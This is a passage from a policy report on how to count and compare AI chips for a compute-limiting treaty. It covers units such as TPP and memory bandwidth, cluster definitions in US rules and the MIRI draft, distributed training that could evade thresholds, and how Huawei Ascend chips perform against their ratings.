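| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Google TPU 8t | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Google TPU 8i | 2.6 | 2.6 |

TPP understates the value of the H20 and the 950DT for decoding. Bandwidth overstates their value for training and undercounts the TPU v6e. A plain count treats all six chips as equal. The TPU 8t ranks above the TPU 8i by TPP but below it by bandwidth.

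Some decode chips go further and keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. They do so because, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), a watt used to move data during decode produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. The first chip from the American company Groq has no external memory and only 230 MB of SRAM, which it can read at up to 80 TB/s. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology for an accelerator that works with its Rubin systems.

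SRAM chips produce the most extreme conversions of all. In FP16, the 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s or about 610 of Groq's first chips. The 610 chips count as follows:

| Measure | 610 Groq chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chip count | 610 |
| TPP | 230 |
| Memory capacity | 1.75 |
| Bandwidth, counting SRAM | 14,600 |
| Bandwidth, counting only external memory | 0 |

The value of a specialised chip also depends on which other chips its owner has. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) compares a rack of Groq chips with Nvidia's A100 and models the two working together. Moving prefill from the Groq rack to the A100 saved at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token, and sending the results back took at most 0.21 milliseconds. The pair always outperformed the Groq rack alone, and outperformed the A100 alone on most practical workloads,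 even over an ordinary 25-gigabit network link. A conversion table would not capture this gain because it gives each chip a fixed value.

### Is inference capacity worth limiting?

An agreement that measures chips in TPP would undercount inference chips. IFP argues that this matters because inference is now part of developing advanced models as well as using them. Companies run existing models to generate synthetic training data, and newer models reason at length before they answer, which improves the answers but takes more computing. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 strengthened this view. According to Rhodium Group, some observers took it as a sign that export controls should cover chips like the H20.

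Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The model attempts a task many times, and training then adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that generating the attempts is mostly decode and depends on memory bandwidth, whereas adjusting the parameters depends on arithmetic. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating attempts, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 at training.

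Inference capacity also determines how many AI agents a state can run. In the earlier example with 64 users per server, a million H20s could run eight million conversations at once, at up to 119 tokens per second each. H100s with the same total TPP could run 1.2 million, at up to 100 tokens per second each. A state could therefore run far more agents on the H20s.

Scher and colleagues take the opposing view and base their main measure on arithmetic. Someone has to train a dangerous model before anyone can run it, so a limit on training could prevent such models from being made. TPP also doesn't undercount a state's H20s for the purpose of such a limit. A million of them at full FP16 speed could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in just under two hours.

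Reinforcement learning does not necessarily require a separate unit either. An agreement could include the operations used to generate attempts when applying the training limit. Generating a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, or 14% of that limit.

Experiments with mixed groups of chips also cast doubt on bandwidth as a guide to reinforcement learning. *RollArt* (2025) trained models on 32 H800s and compared three groups of chips, of about equal cost, for generating attempts at tasks that required the model to act over many steps. The table also gives each group's size in H100-equivalents.

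| Chips generating attempts | By arithmetic | By bandwidth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 H20s | 31 | 248 | slowest |
| 72 H800s | 72 | 72 | second |
| 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 68 | 93 | fastest |

The H20 group had by far the most bandwidth but came last, because many of the tasks involved frequent prefill. Ranking the groups by arithmetic also gives the wrong order, but it only swaps two groups with almost equal scores.

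Much of the disagreement depends on whether the models that worry the parties already exist. If they don't, limiting training is the more direct safeguard, and arithmetic throughput is the natural thing to measure. If they do, a training limit still lets each state run as many copies as its chips allow, and a total in TPP could understate the number of copies several times over.

### Bandwidth as the only unit

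Memory bandwidth has some real advantages as a unit of account. A byte is a byte in every number format, so the disputes over FP16, FP4 and sparsity disappear. Like TPP, it follows from the design of the chip. An H100 has 5,120 data lines to its memory, each carrying about 5.23 billion bits per second:

5,120 × 5.23 billion ÷ 8 = 3.35 trillion bytes per second

Inspectors could check part of a chip's declared memory bandwidth by counting its memory stacks. A state could still declare a low data rate and raise it later, much as it could with a processor's clock speed. IFP proposed bandwidth as an additional measure for export controls, alongside TPP and performance density.

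But even for inference, bandwidth predicts measured speed poorly when the chips differ in other ways. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) ran a language model on three chips at several power limits. At 700 watts, the H200 produced only 10% more tokens per second than the H100, despite having 43% more bandwidth. AMD's MI300X produced 17% fewer, although its rated bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s is 58% higher than the H100's. The MI300X's rated FP16 throughput is also higher, so neither bandwidth nor arithmetic would have predicted its lower speed.

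Software can change how many tokens chips generate with a given memory bandwidth. *The 1/W Law* puts the time eight H100s need to read a 70-billion-parameter model at 6.72 milliseconds in FP16 and 3.36 in FP8. Switching formats would therefore almost double the number of tokens in some workloads, with no change in the declaration. Speculative decoding also produces more tokens per reading of the parameters, by drafting several tokens with little compute and having the full model check them together.

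The unit would need a precise rule for SRAM. If it counted only external memory, as in the "total DRAM bandwidth" of the US licensing rule of January 2026 described by Baker McKenzie, a state could build a large stock of Groq-style chips and declare nothing. Counting SRAM would close that gap, but ordinary GPUs contain SRAM too. The H100 NVL, for example, has a 60 MB cache shared by all its cores and smaller memories inside each core. The parties would have to agree on which of these to include and how to measure their speed.

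A bandwidth unit would also narrow the measured gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that Chinese chips were catching up with foreign rivals in memory bandwidth and could match them within a generation, though export controls on HBM are an obstacle. Chinese negotiators might welcome a smaller gap if the declarations were used only to compare the two countries, but regret it if they were used to enforce a cap.

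A state could most easily exploit a cap on total memory bandwidth by building chips that do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they move. A limit equal to the bandwidth of a million H100s would allow about two million TPU v6e chips, which together can do as much FP16 arithmetic as 1.9 million H100s. Large training runs reuse data heavily enough to benefit from such chips, so the state could nearly double its training capacity without raising its declared total.

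## Interconnect and which chips count together

A country's total memory bandwidth at least has a physical meaning, since it is the amount of data that all of the country's chips could read in one second if they ran at once. Interconnect bandwidth has no such total, because it describes how well particular chips work together as one machine.

Suppose a state owns 1,000 H100s. Each has 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, so the total is 900 TB per second. That total is the same whether the chips are in one hall with a fast network between servers or in 125 towns with eight chips each. In one hall, the chips could train one large model together, but servers in separate towns might exchange results over office internet lines of 1 gigabit (0.125 GB) per second, about 7,000 times slower than a single chip's NVLink.

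A chip's datasheet covers only part of the network. NVLink usually joins the eight H100s inside a server, and operators buy the switches and cables that connect servers separately. Two states with identical chips can therefore have very different clusters.

Engineers use bisection bandwidth to measure the network of a whole machine. They divide the machine into two equal halves where the connection between them is weakest, then add up the bandwidth of the links that cross the divide. A country with two equal data centres and no link between them would have a bisection bandwidth of zero, however fast the network inside each one.

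For these reasons, drafters have mostly used interconnect to decide which chips to count together, and then added up those chips' arithmetic speeds. The first US controls on AI chips instead made interconnect one of two conditions for controlling a single chip.

### The link-speed test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued those controls on 7 October 2022. Under the original version of entry 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

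- a processing score of 4,800 or more (the forerunner of TPP)
- a total transfer rate of 600 GB per second or more, adding both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs

The transfer rate left out connections to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so a chip's memory bandwidth did not count. The entry also covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 GB per second, so a maker couldn't avoid the entry with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

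But there was no limit on arithmetic speed for chips with slower links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower NVLink. The table adds each chip's NVLink and PCIe rates.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate, GB/s | Controlled in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 + 64 = 464 | No |
| H100 SXM | 15,824 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Yes |
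| H800 SXM | 15,824 | 400 + 128 = 528 | No |

The A800 lost a third of its NVLink speed and the H800 more than half, but both kept all of the arithmetic speed that AI training depends on. The cuts slowed only traffic between chips in the same server, because traffic between servers went through separate network adapters, which could run as fast as before.

A buyer could still train a large model with these chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days, a run that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit they propose. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slow links partly in software, by scheduling data transfers to overlap with calculations. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks (15%) for managing communication, though a cluster of H100s would probably have needed to reserve some too.

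By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It removed the transfer rate from the thresholds, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. In a reply to public comments in the same document, the Bureau said it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new thresholds use only TPP and performance density.

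A declaration that counted only chips above a minimum link speed would give states the same loophole. A minimum of 600 GB per second would have excluded every A800 and H800 in ChinaTalk's estimate, which together amount to about 155,000 H100-equivalents.

### Where one cluster ends

Interconnect is more naturally used to define groups of chips. Three American texts use it this way, but they define quite different groups.

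Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. The rule covered machines that were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The links could be "transitive", so two machines counted together if each was connected to a third. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

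The order did not specify a number format or mention sparsity, so its threshold equals about 101,000 H100s in dense FP16, 51,000 in dense FP8, or 25,000 in FP8 with sparsity, depending on which is used. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a more permanent reporting rule that excluded sparsity and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, but never finalised it.

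The MIRI draft uses a much broader definition. Chips form one networked cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate servers, or are networked to work on tasks together. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would be unlikely to form a cluster by accident.

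The word "total" could be misleading when applied to bandwidth. If inspectors add up every line, thirty office computers with lines of 1 gigabit per second have a total of 30 gigabits per second, but no two of them can exchange data faster than 1 gigabit per second. An annex would have to specify which links to add.

The newest definition comes from the US rule of November 2026 on remote access. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised since 2009 that its regulations did not cover selling computing power over a network. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In its October 2023 rule, BIS had already asked cloud providers for comments on this problem.

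The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million aggregate TPP, about 758 H100s, at one data centre or across "linked data centers".

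Sites count as linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster describes this definition as depending on how the sites work together rather than on a particular network speed. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power they sell to the affected customers.

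| | Executive order, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | US rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^20 operations per second | 16 H100-equivalents, by TPP or memory | 12 million TPP |
| Number of H100s | 25,000–101,000 | 16 | 758 |
| Chips that count together | In one data centre and on a network above 100 Gbit/s | In one place, or above 25 Gbit/s between servers, or networked for joint work | In one data centre or in linked ones |
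| Consequence | Report to the US government | Declaration and monitoring | Export licence |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 hours | 2 years | 15 days |

The last row assumes 50% utilization, and FP8 arithmetic for the two thresholds that use TPP. A cluster at the executive order's threshold could do the draft's forbidden training run in an afternoon, so the order would do little to help enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. Its purpose was to inform the government about the very largest clusters.

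The definitions also differ in how they treat separate buildings. An operator might have 400 H100s in each of two buildings 30 kilometres apart, connected by a line of 50 gigabits per second. The executive order would not have added the buildings together, because they are not one data centre and the line is too slow. Under the MIRI draft, each building is a covered cluster by itself. Under the new US rule, each building has 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million. If the operator ran the two buildings as one, renting all the chips to Chinese companies would require a licence.

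A count under the US rule can therefore change without anyone moving a chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, then cross it by signing another contract. The rule covers such changes of use, which suits an export control meant to keep computing power from particular customers. A national declaration based on the same test would need continual updates from every cloud company about its customer contracts.

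### The memory limit on small clusters

MIRI's two versions also differ on what to measure inside a cluster. The notes to the first version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explain the threshold only in terms of H100-equivalents and training speed. The later draft adds the limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory.

For Nvidia's H20, which combines slow arithmetic with a large memory, the new limit makes a big difference:

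By TPP: 253,184 ÷ 2,368 = 106.9, so 107 chips exceed the limit

By memory: 1,280 ÷ 96 = 13.3, so 14 chips exceed the limit

Fourteen H20s have the arithmetic speed of only about two H100s. The next table gives the number of chips needed to exceed each limit for more chip models.

| Chip | By TPP | By memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | 17 | 10 |
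| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 18 | 41 |

The memory limit makes the rule stricter for the H20, A100 and H200. It makes no difference for Rubin or TPU v6e chips, which exceed the TPP limit first.

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, in which a state spreads a forbidden run over many small sites. They do not explain how the limit would do this, but memory matters because common methods of training over slow links keep a full copy of the model at every site. Standard training software needs about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the latest correction to it, and 12 for more precise records for calculating the next correction.

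Without the memory limit, an undeclared site could have 106 H20s with 10,176 GB of memory, enough to train a model with up to 636 billion parameters. With the limit, the largest model it could train this way would have 80 billion parameters. Both figures are upper bounds because training also uses memory to store intermediate results.

The limit has a gap because it counts only the accelerators' memory. Training software can move the 12 bytes of records into a server's ordinary memory, which leaves 4 bytes per parameter on the chips. The same 1,280 GB could then hold a model of 320 billion parameters, but training would be slower. A site could also train one part of a larger model and pass its results to the next site, but this would require much more traffic between them.

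### Splitting a fleet below the threshold

Any threshold for clusters gives a state a reason to keep its chips in smaller groups. To hide 100,000 H100s from MIRI's register, a state would need 6,250 separate buildings with sixteen chips in each. Hiding a million H20s would take about 9,400 buildings under the TPP limit alone and about 77,000 with the memory limit as well.

The draft forbids parties from breaking up clusters to evade the rules, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or keeping chips in so many places that inspectors can't monitor them all. But a state that intends to cheat would ignore those promises, so protection depends on the chance of discovery. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They would let the agreement's technical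 body lower the threshold, for instance to eight H100-equivalents, but smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

A state could reach the training limit in just over a week with a hundred hidden sites of sixteen H100s each, if the sites worked together without losses. The 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million at the 2025 prices in the draft.

How large the losses would be depends on how often the sites need to exchange data. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples and combine their corrections after every step. Suppose the hundred sites are training a model with 60 billion parameters, and each processes 40,000 tokens per step:

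Arithmetic per step: 6 × 60 billion × 40,000 = 1.44 × 10^16 FLOP, or 0.9 seconds

Data to send per step: 60 billion × 2 bytes = 120 GB, or 38 seconds at 25 gigabits per second

The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, even if the lines between sites ran at the fastest speed at which the draft still counts the sites separately. A bandwidth threshold therefore looked like a sensible way to separate one machine from many.

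Newer training methods, such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, weaken that argument. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small language models, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the hundred sites combined their changes every 500 steps, they would do about seven and a half minutes of arithmetic between transfers, and the same 38-second transfer of 120 GB would add only about 8% to the training time.

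Later projects have used this approach over the public internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The company used up to 14 servers at a time on three continents and reported that they spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the amount at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Each server had eight H100s, half the number in the draft's cluster threshold.

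Volunteers trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet in 2026 using about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the draft's absolute limit.

These results suggest that distance adds little waiting time. However, when sites train separately for longer, their copies of the model diverge, and combining them can give a worse model for the same amount of arithmetic. The problem tends to grow with the number of sites. A later Google study of DiLoCo found that it was smaller for larger models, but the study tested no more than eight groups. A hidden network of a hundred sites might produce a weaker model or need considerably more arithmetic to reach the same quality.

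It would also have to avoid attention. In the example above, each site would send an average of about 2 gigabits per second, day and night, in regular bursts. An internet provider or intelligence agency could notice this traffic, particularly if the building had no obvious need for such a connection. Compressing the data would make it less conspicuous.

The MIRI definition partly accounts for this kind of training. It counts chips together if they are networked to perform workloads together, so the hundred sites would form a single covered cluster however slow their lines were, as would the servers that trained INTELLECT-1. This closes the legal loophole, but to apply the rule, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were doing, which a cable speed test would not provide.

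### A national total without clusters

If a treaty counts every chip regardless of location, splitting a fleet across sites doesn't lower the total. The parties also avoid arguments about whether two buildings are linked, and the total stays the same when an operator lays a new cable. Inspectors still have to find the chips at small sites, but a state can't claim those chips are exempt.

This simple total does not show what the chips can do together. A state with 100,000 H100s on a single campus with a fast network could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at 50% utilization in FP8. A state with the same chips spread across 1,000 unconnected sites would find that run much harder, but it would declare the same 1.58 billion TPP.

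A rule could deliberately create differences in interconnect bandwidth. Article VII of the MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the data-centre network, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Two states could then have equal totals although only one had its chips under such restrictions.

One remedy is to publish facts about clusters alongside the national total, such as the size of the largest cluster and the share of TPP in clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The register in the MIRI draft would already contain most of this data. Inspectors would still have to check how the operator had connected the servers, especially in systems that join hundreds of chips, such as Huawei's.

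The importance of these extra figures will depend on how well chips at distant sites can train a model together. While distance makes this inefficient, the national total overstates how large a training run a state with scattered chips could carry out, so the size of its largest cluster is useful to know. As distributed training methods like DiLoCo improve, scattered chips become more useful for training, and the national total becomes a better guide to the largest model a state could train.

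## Huawei's chips and the gap between rated and delivered speed

Adding up datasheet ratings treats a rated operation as worth the same on every chip. Huawei's Ascend chips are the hardest test of that assumption, because they make up a large part of China's domestic stock and outside analysts doubt that they perform as well as their ratings suggest. ChinaTalk converts them at rated speed but leaves open how good the chips and their software are. If the doubts are justified, a declaration based on ratings would overstate China's computing power.

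### Where the speed goes

Utilization, the share of its dense peak that a chip achieves in real work, can be written as a formula:

utilization = operations the task needs ÷ (number of chips × dense peak × time)

Suppose 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, each rated at 752 TFLOP/s in FP16, complete 2.6 × 10^22 operations of training in a day. At their rated speed they would have completed 6.5 × 10^22, so their utilization is 40%.

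*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, contains the most detailed public measurements of Ascend chips. CloudMatrix384 is a "supernode", Huawei's term for a large group of chips that share one fast network and work as a single machine. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. The engineers ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 910Cs.

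Large matrix multiplications, tested alone, reached 77–83% of the chip's INT8 peak. Prefill as a whole reached only about 28%, on the rough assumption that each token needs 74 billion operations. Part of the difference comes from work this count leaves out, but much of it comes from time the chip spends waiting.

Software can shorten the waits. When the engineers split the work into two batches, so that the chips could process one while exchanging data for the other, prefill became 23–31% faster. Uneven loads also slow prefill. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts, so chips with popular experts take longer and the others have to wait. The engineers projected that a perfectly even load would make prefill another 18% faster.

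Networking reduces delivered speed more as more chips work together. In a test of sending tokens to experts, bandwidth per processor die fell from 71 GB per second with 8 dies to 54 GB per second with 256. The chips also wait for memory during decode. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, which corresponds to about 10% of its INT8 peak.

Faults matter most in long training runs, where one broken part can stop thousands of chips. Huawei expects its next supernode, based on the Ascend 960, to be available 99.8% of the time (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). If a job needed 100 such supernodes at once, with no spares, and they failed independently, all of them would be working only about 82% of the time.

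### The newer chip with the lower score

Even the 910C's rated speed varies by source. The CloudMatrix paper's efficiency figures imply 752 TFLOP/s in FP16, and Cottier and Bye base their figure of 0.76 H100-equivalents on that rating. In a keynote, Huawei executive Eric Xu gave a total of up to 300 petaflops for 384 chips, or 781 TFLOP/s each (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Tom's Hardware lists up to 800 TFLOP/s (*Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*). For the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, the highest rating gives about 44,000 more H100-equivalents than the lowest.

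The Ascend 950, which Huawei launched in 2026, has a lower rating on most measures. Xu listed 1 petaflop (1,000 TFLOP/s) in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4. He said the chip supports FP16 but gave no speed for it, so the table assumes half the FP8 speed.

| H100-equivalents per chip | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.76 | about 0.51 |
| 8-bit, either INT8 or FP8 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| FP8 only | 0.38 | 0.51 |
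| FP4 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| TPP | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The 910C has no FP8 mode, so a rule that accepted FP8 but not INT8 would count it at its FP16 speed, which is half its INT8 speed. In the FP4 row, the 910C and the H100 run 4-bit numbers at their 8-bit speeds because neither has an FP4 mode. The TPP is about 12,000 for the 910C and 8,000 for the 950.

According to Epoch AI, the drop likely stems from a change in manufacturing. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 mm² each, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

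The 950 is still the better chip for some purposes. It has 2.5 times the 910C's interconnect bandwidth and is a third faster on 4-bit numbers. Huawei also used some of the 950's smaller silicon area to support the programming style used by Nvidia's software, which should make the rated speed easier to reach. Xu described a proprietary 8-bit format, HiF8, with precision close to FP16. If it works as well as he said, developers could use it for some jobs that now need FP16, and an FP16 rating would undervalue the chip.

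If a state replaced 100,000 910Cs with 100,000 950s, its declared total would fall from 76,000 H100-equivalents to about 51,000. Under a cap, it could then add another 50,000 of the new chips. The rating would rise again with the Ascend 960, which Xu's roadmap lists at 2 petaflops in FP8, about the same as an H100. Huawei has brought the first version forward to early 2027.

Digitimes' *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) compares the prefill version of Huawei's 950 with the H20, Nvidia's export chip. By rated 8-bit arithmetic, the 950PR is 3.4 times as fast as the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only 0.4 times as high. The marketing claim of "nearly 3x" could describe a particular workload, but negotiators would still need a defined unit to count either chip.

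### Huawei's own tests against Nvidia

The CloudMatrix engineers used 160 chips for decode and 96 for prefill, and ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had converted to INT8. The conversion did little harm to the model's answers, which scored close to those of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks (for example, 90.8% against 91.1% on a widely used general-knowledge test).

For comparison, the engineers used published results for Nvidia chips. The H100 figures come from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. DeepSeek published two sets of figures for its H800s, one from its everyday service and one from a controlled test, or "profile". The table shows tokens per second for each chip.

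| Comparison | Ascend 910C | Nvidia chip | 910C ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, H100 | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Prefill with a perfectly even load, H100 | 6,688 | 7,417 | 0.90 |
| Prefill with a perfectly even load, H800 profile | 6,688 | 7,839 | 0.85 |
| Prefill, H800 in everyday service | 5,655 | 4,026 | 1.40 |
| Decode, H100 | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
| Decode, H800 profile | 1,943 | 2,325 | 0.84 |
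| Decode, H800 in everyday service | 1,943 | 1,850 | 1.05 |

The rows for everyday service are the least fair comparisons, because a real service has to handle irregular demand and Huawei's test did not. In the other rows, the 910C performs at 0.84 to 0.90 of an Nvidia chip, above its rated 0.76, so these results give no reason to discount the rating.

The good result has plausible technical causes. The 910C has nearly the same memory bandwidth as the H100, which helps with decode, and CloudMatrix's network is fast. In the test of sending tokens to experts with 256 participants, the Huawei system took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 for the H800 system. Huawei's attention software, which runs the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, reached 65.4% of the 910C's peak arithmetic speed, close to the 66.7% that DeepSeek's software reached on the H800.

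But Huawei had an incentive to present its system well, and an ordinary customer might get lower speeds. Huawei's specialists tuned the software for one model, and they did not rerun the Nvidia tests under matching conditions. During decode, the H100s handled 128 requests each and the 910Cs handled 96. Both decode results assume that 70% of the tokens drafted in advance are usable, and the figures for a perfectly even load are projections.

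DeepSeek's researchers reached a lower figure, concluding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At 0.60 each, Huawei's 907,000 chips come to 544,000 H100-equivalents. At 0.90, the best result in Huawei's comparison with the H100, they come to 816,000. The rated total of about 690,000 is near the middle of that range.

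### Training on Ascend

Training is a harder test than inference because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, which translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

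A conversion table written just after that failure might have given Ascend chips very little credit for training, and it would soon have looked out of date. By June 2026, a growing number of Chinese laboratories were trying to move earlier stages of training onto domestic chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

That month, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910C chips, adjusting all of its parameters (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and it needs much less computing than that first stage, called pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers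 as successful with inference but struggling with training.

Larger projects followed. In July, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model it built without Nvidia hardware. The model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*. In November, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it pretrained on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token (Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*).

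These projects prove that Ascend chips can train large models, which the R2 failure had put in doubt. They don't establish how efficiently the chips do it. To work that out for Xing4.1-Preview, an analyst would need the number of training tokens and the length of the run. If China Telecom had used 10 trillion tokens, for example, the calculation would be:

Operations needed: 6 × 17 billion × 10 trillion = 1.02 × 10^24

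Combined FP16 peak: 8,192 × 752 TFLOP/s = 6.16 × 10^18 per second

Time at full speed: about 1.9 days

A run of 4.8 days would then mean 40% utilization, and a run of 9.6 days would mean 20%. A developer can also choose a model that suits its chips. China Telecom's researchers redesigned their model to make better use of the 910C, as Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports. A measurement from that run might therefore overstate the chip's speed on another laboratory's model.

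### How much a discount would change the comparison

Epoch AI's 2026 assessment of Huawei and Nvidia uses rated speeds. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. Each 950PR or 950DT counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76, which gives roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's own model gives 880,000.

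Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, a gap that Somala and Bye summarise as roughly 25-fold. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%. Epoch calls its measure TPP, but according to its notes, it uses the ratio of chips' FP8 speeds, with FP16 speeds for the 910C. Nvidia's B300 would count for more under the US formula than under Epoch's method.

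The estimate of Huawei's chip numbers is fairly reliable. For 2025, Epoch estimates 800,000 chips, and the market research firm IDC counts 812,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Converting those chips into a common unit of compute is less certain. Epoch expects Huawei's real performance to trail Nvidia's by more than the ratings suggest, because Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

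As a rough test of how much this matters, the table applies the ratios from the two sets of 910C results to all of Huawei's 2026 chips, although nobody has shown that the 950 behaves like the 910C.

| Basis | Huawei's 2026 output, H100-equivalents | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 880,000 | 26-fold |
| DeepSeek's 0.60 instead of 0.76 | 695,000 | 33-fold |
| Huawei's 0.90 instead of 0.76 | 1,040,000 | 22-fold |

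The choice changes Huawei's total by up to 50%, but Nvidia remains far ahead in every row, so a software discount makes little difference to a broad comparison of the two companies. It would matter much more in a treaty that allowed each side a fixed number of H100-equivalents.

### Discounting for weak software

The case for a discount is that governments care about what another country can do with its chips. If a million Ascend 910Cs do the work of 600,000 H100s, counting them as 760,000 exaggerates the threat. Under a cap, counting rated speed would also count speed China can't use against its allowance. A limit of one million H100-equivalents would permit 1.32 million 910Cs at the rated 0.76, but at DeepSeek's figure those chips would do the work of only 790,000 H100s.

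The main objection is that software can improve after the parties agree on the discount. With a factor of 0.60, the same limit would permit 1.67 million 910Cs. If better software later raised their performance to 0.90, they would match 1.5 million H100s, and the state would be 50% over the intended limit without adding a chip.

Improvements of that size are realistic. Epoch AI cites tests of one Nvidia rack model in which each GPU produced 1,920 tokens per second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025, which would let outside developers find and fix problems. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips in its own service (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Other companies can now use it on chips they already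 own.

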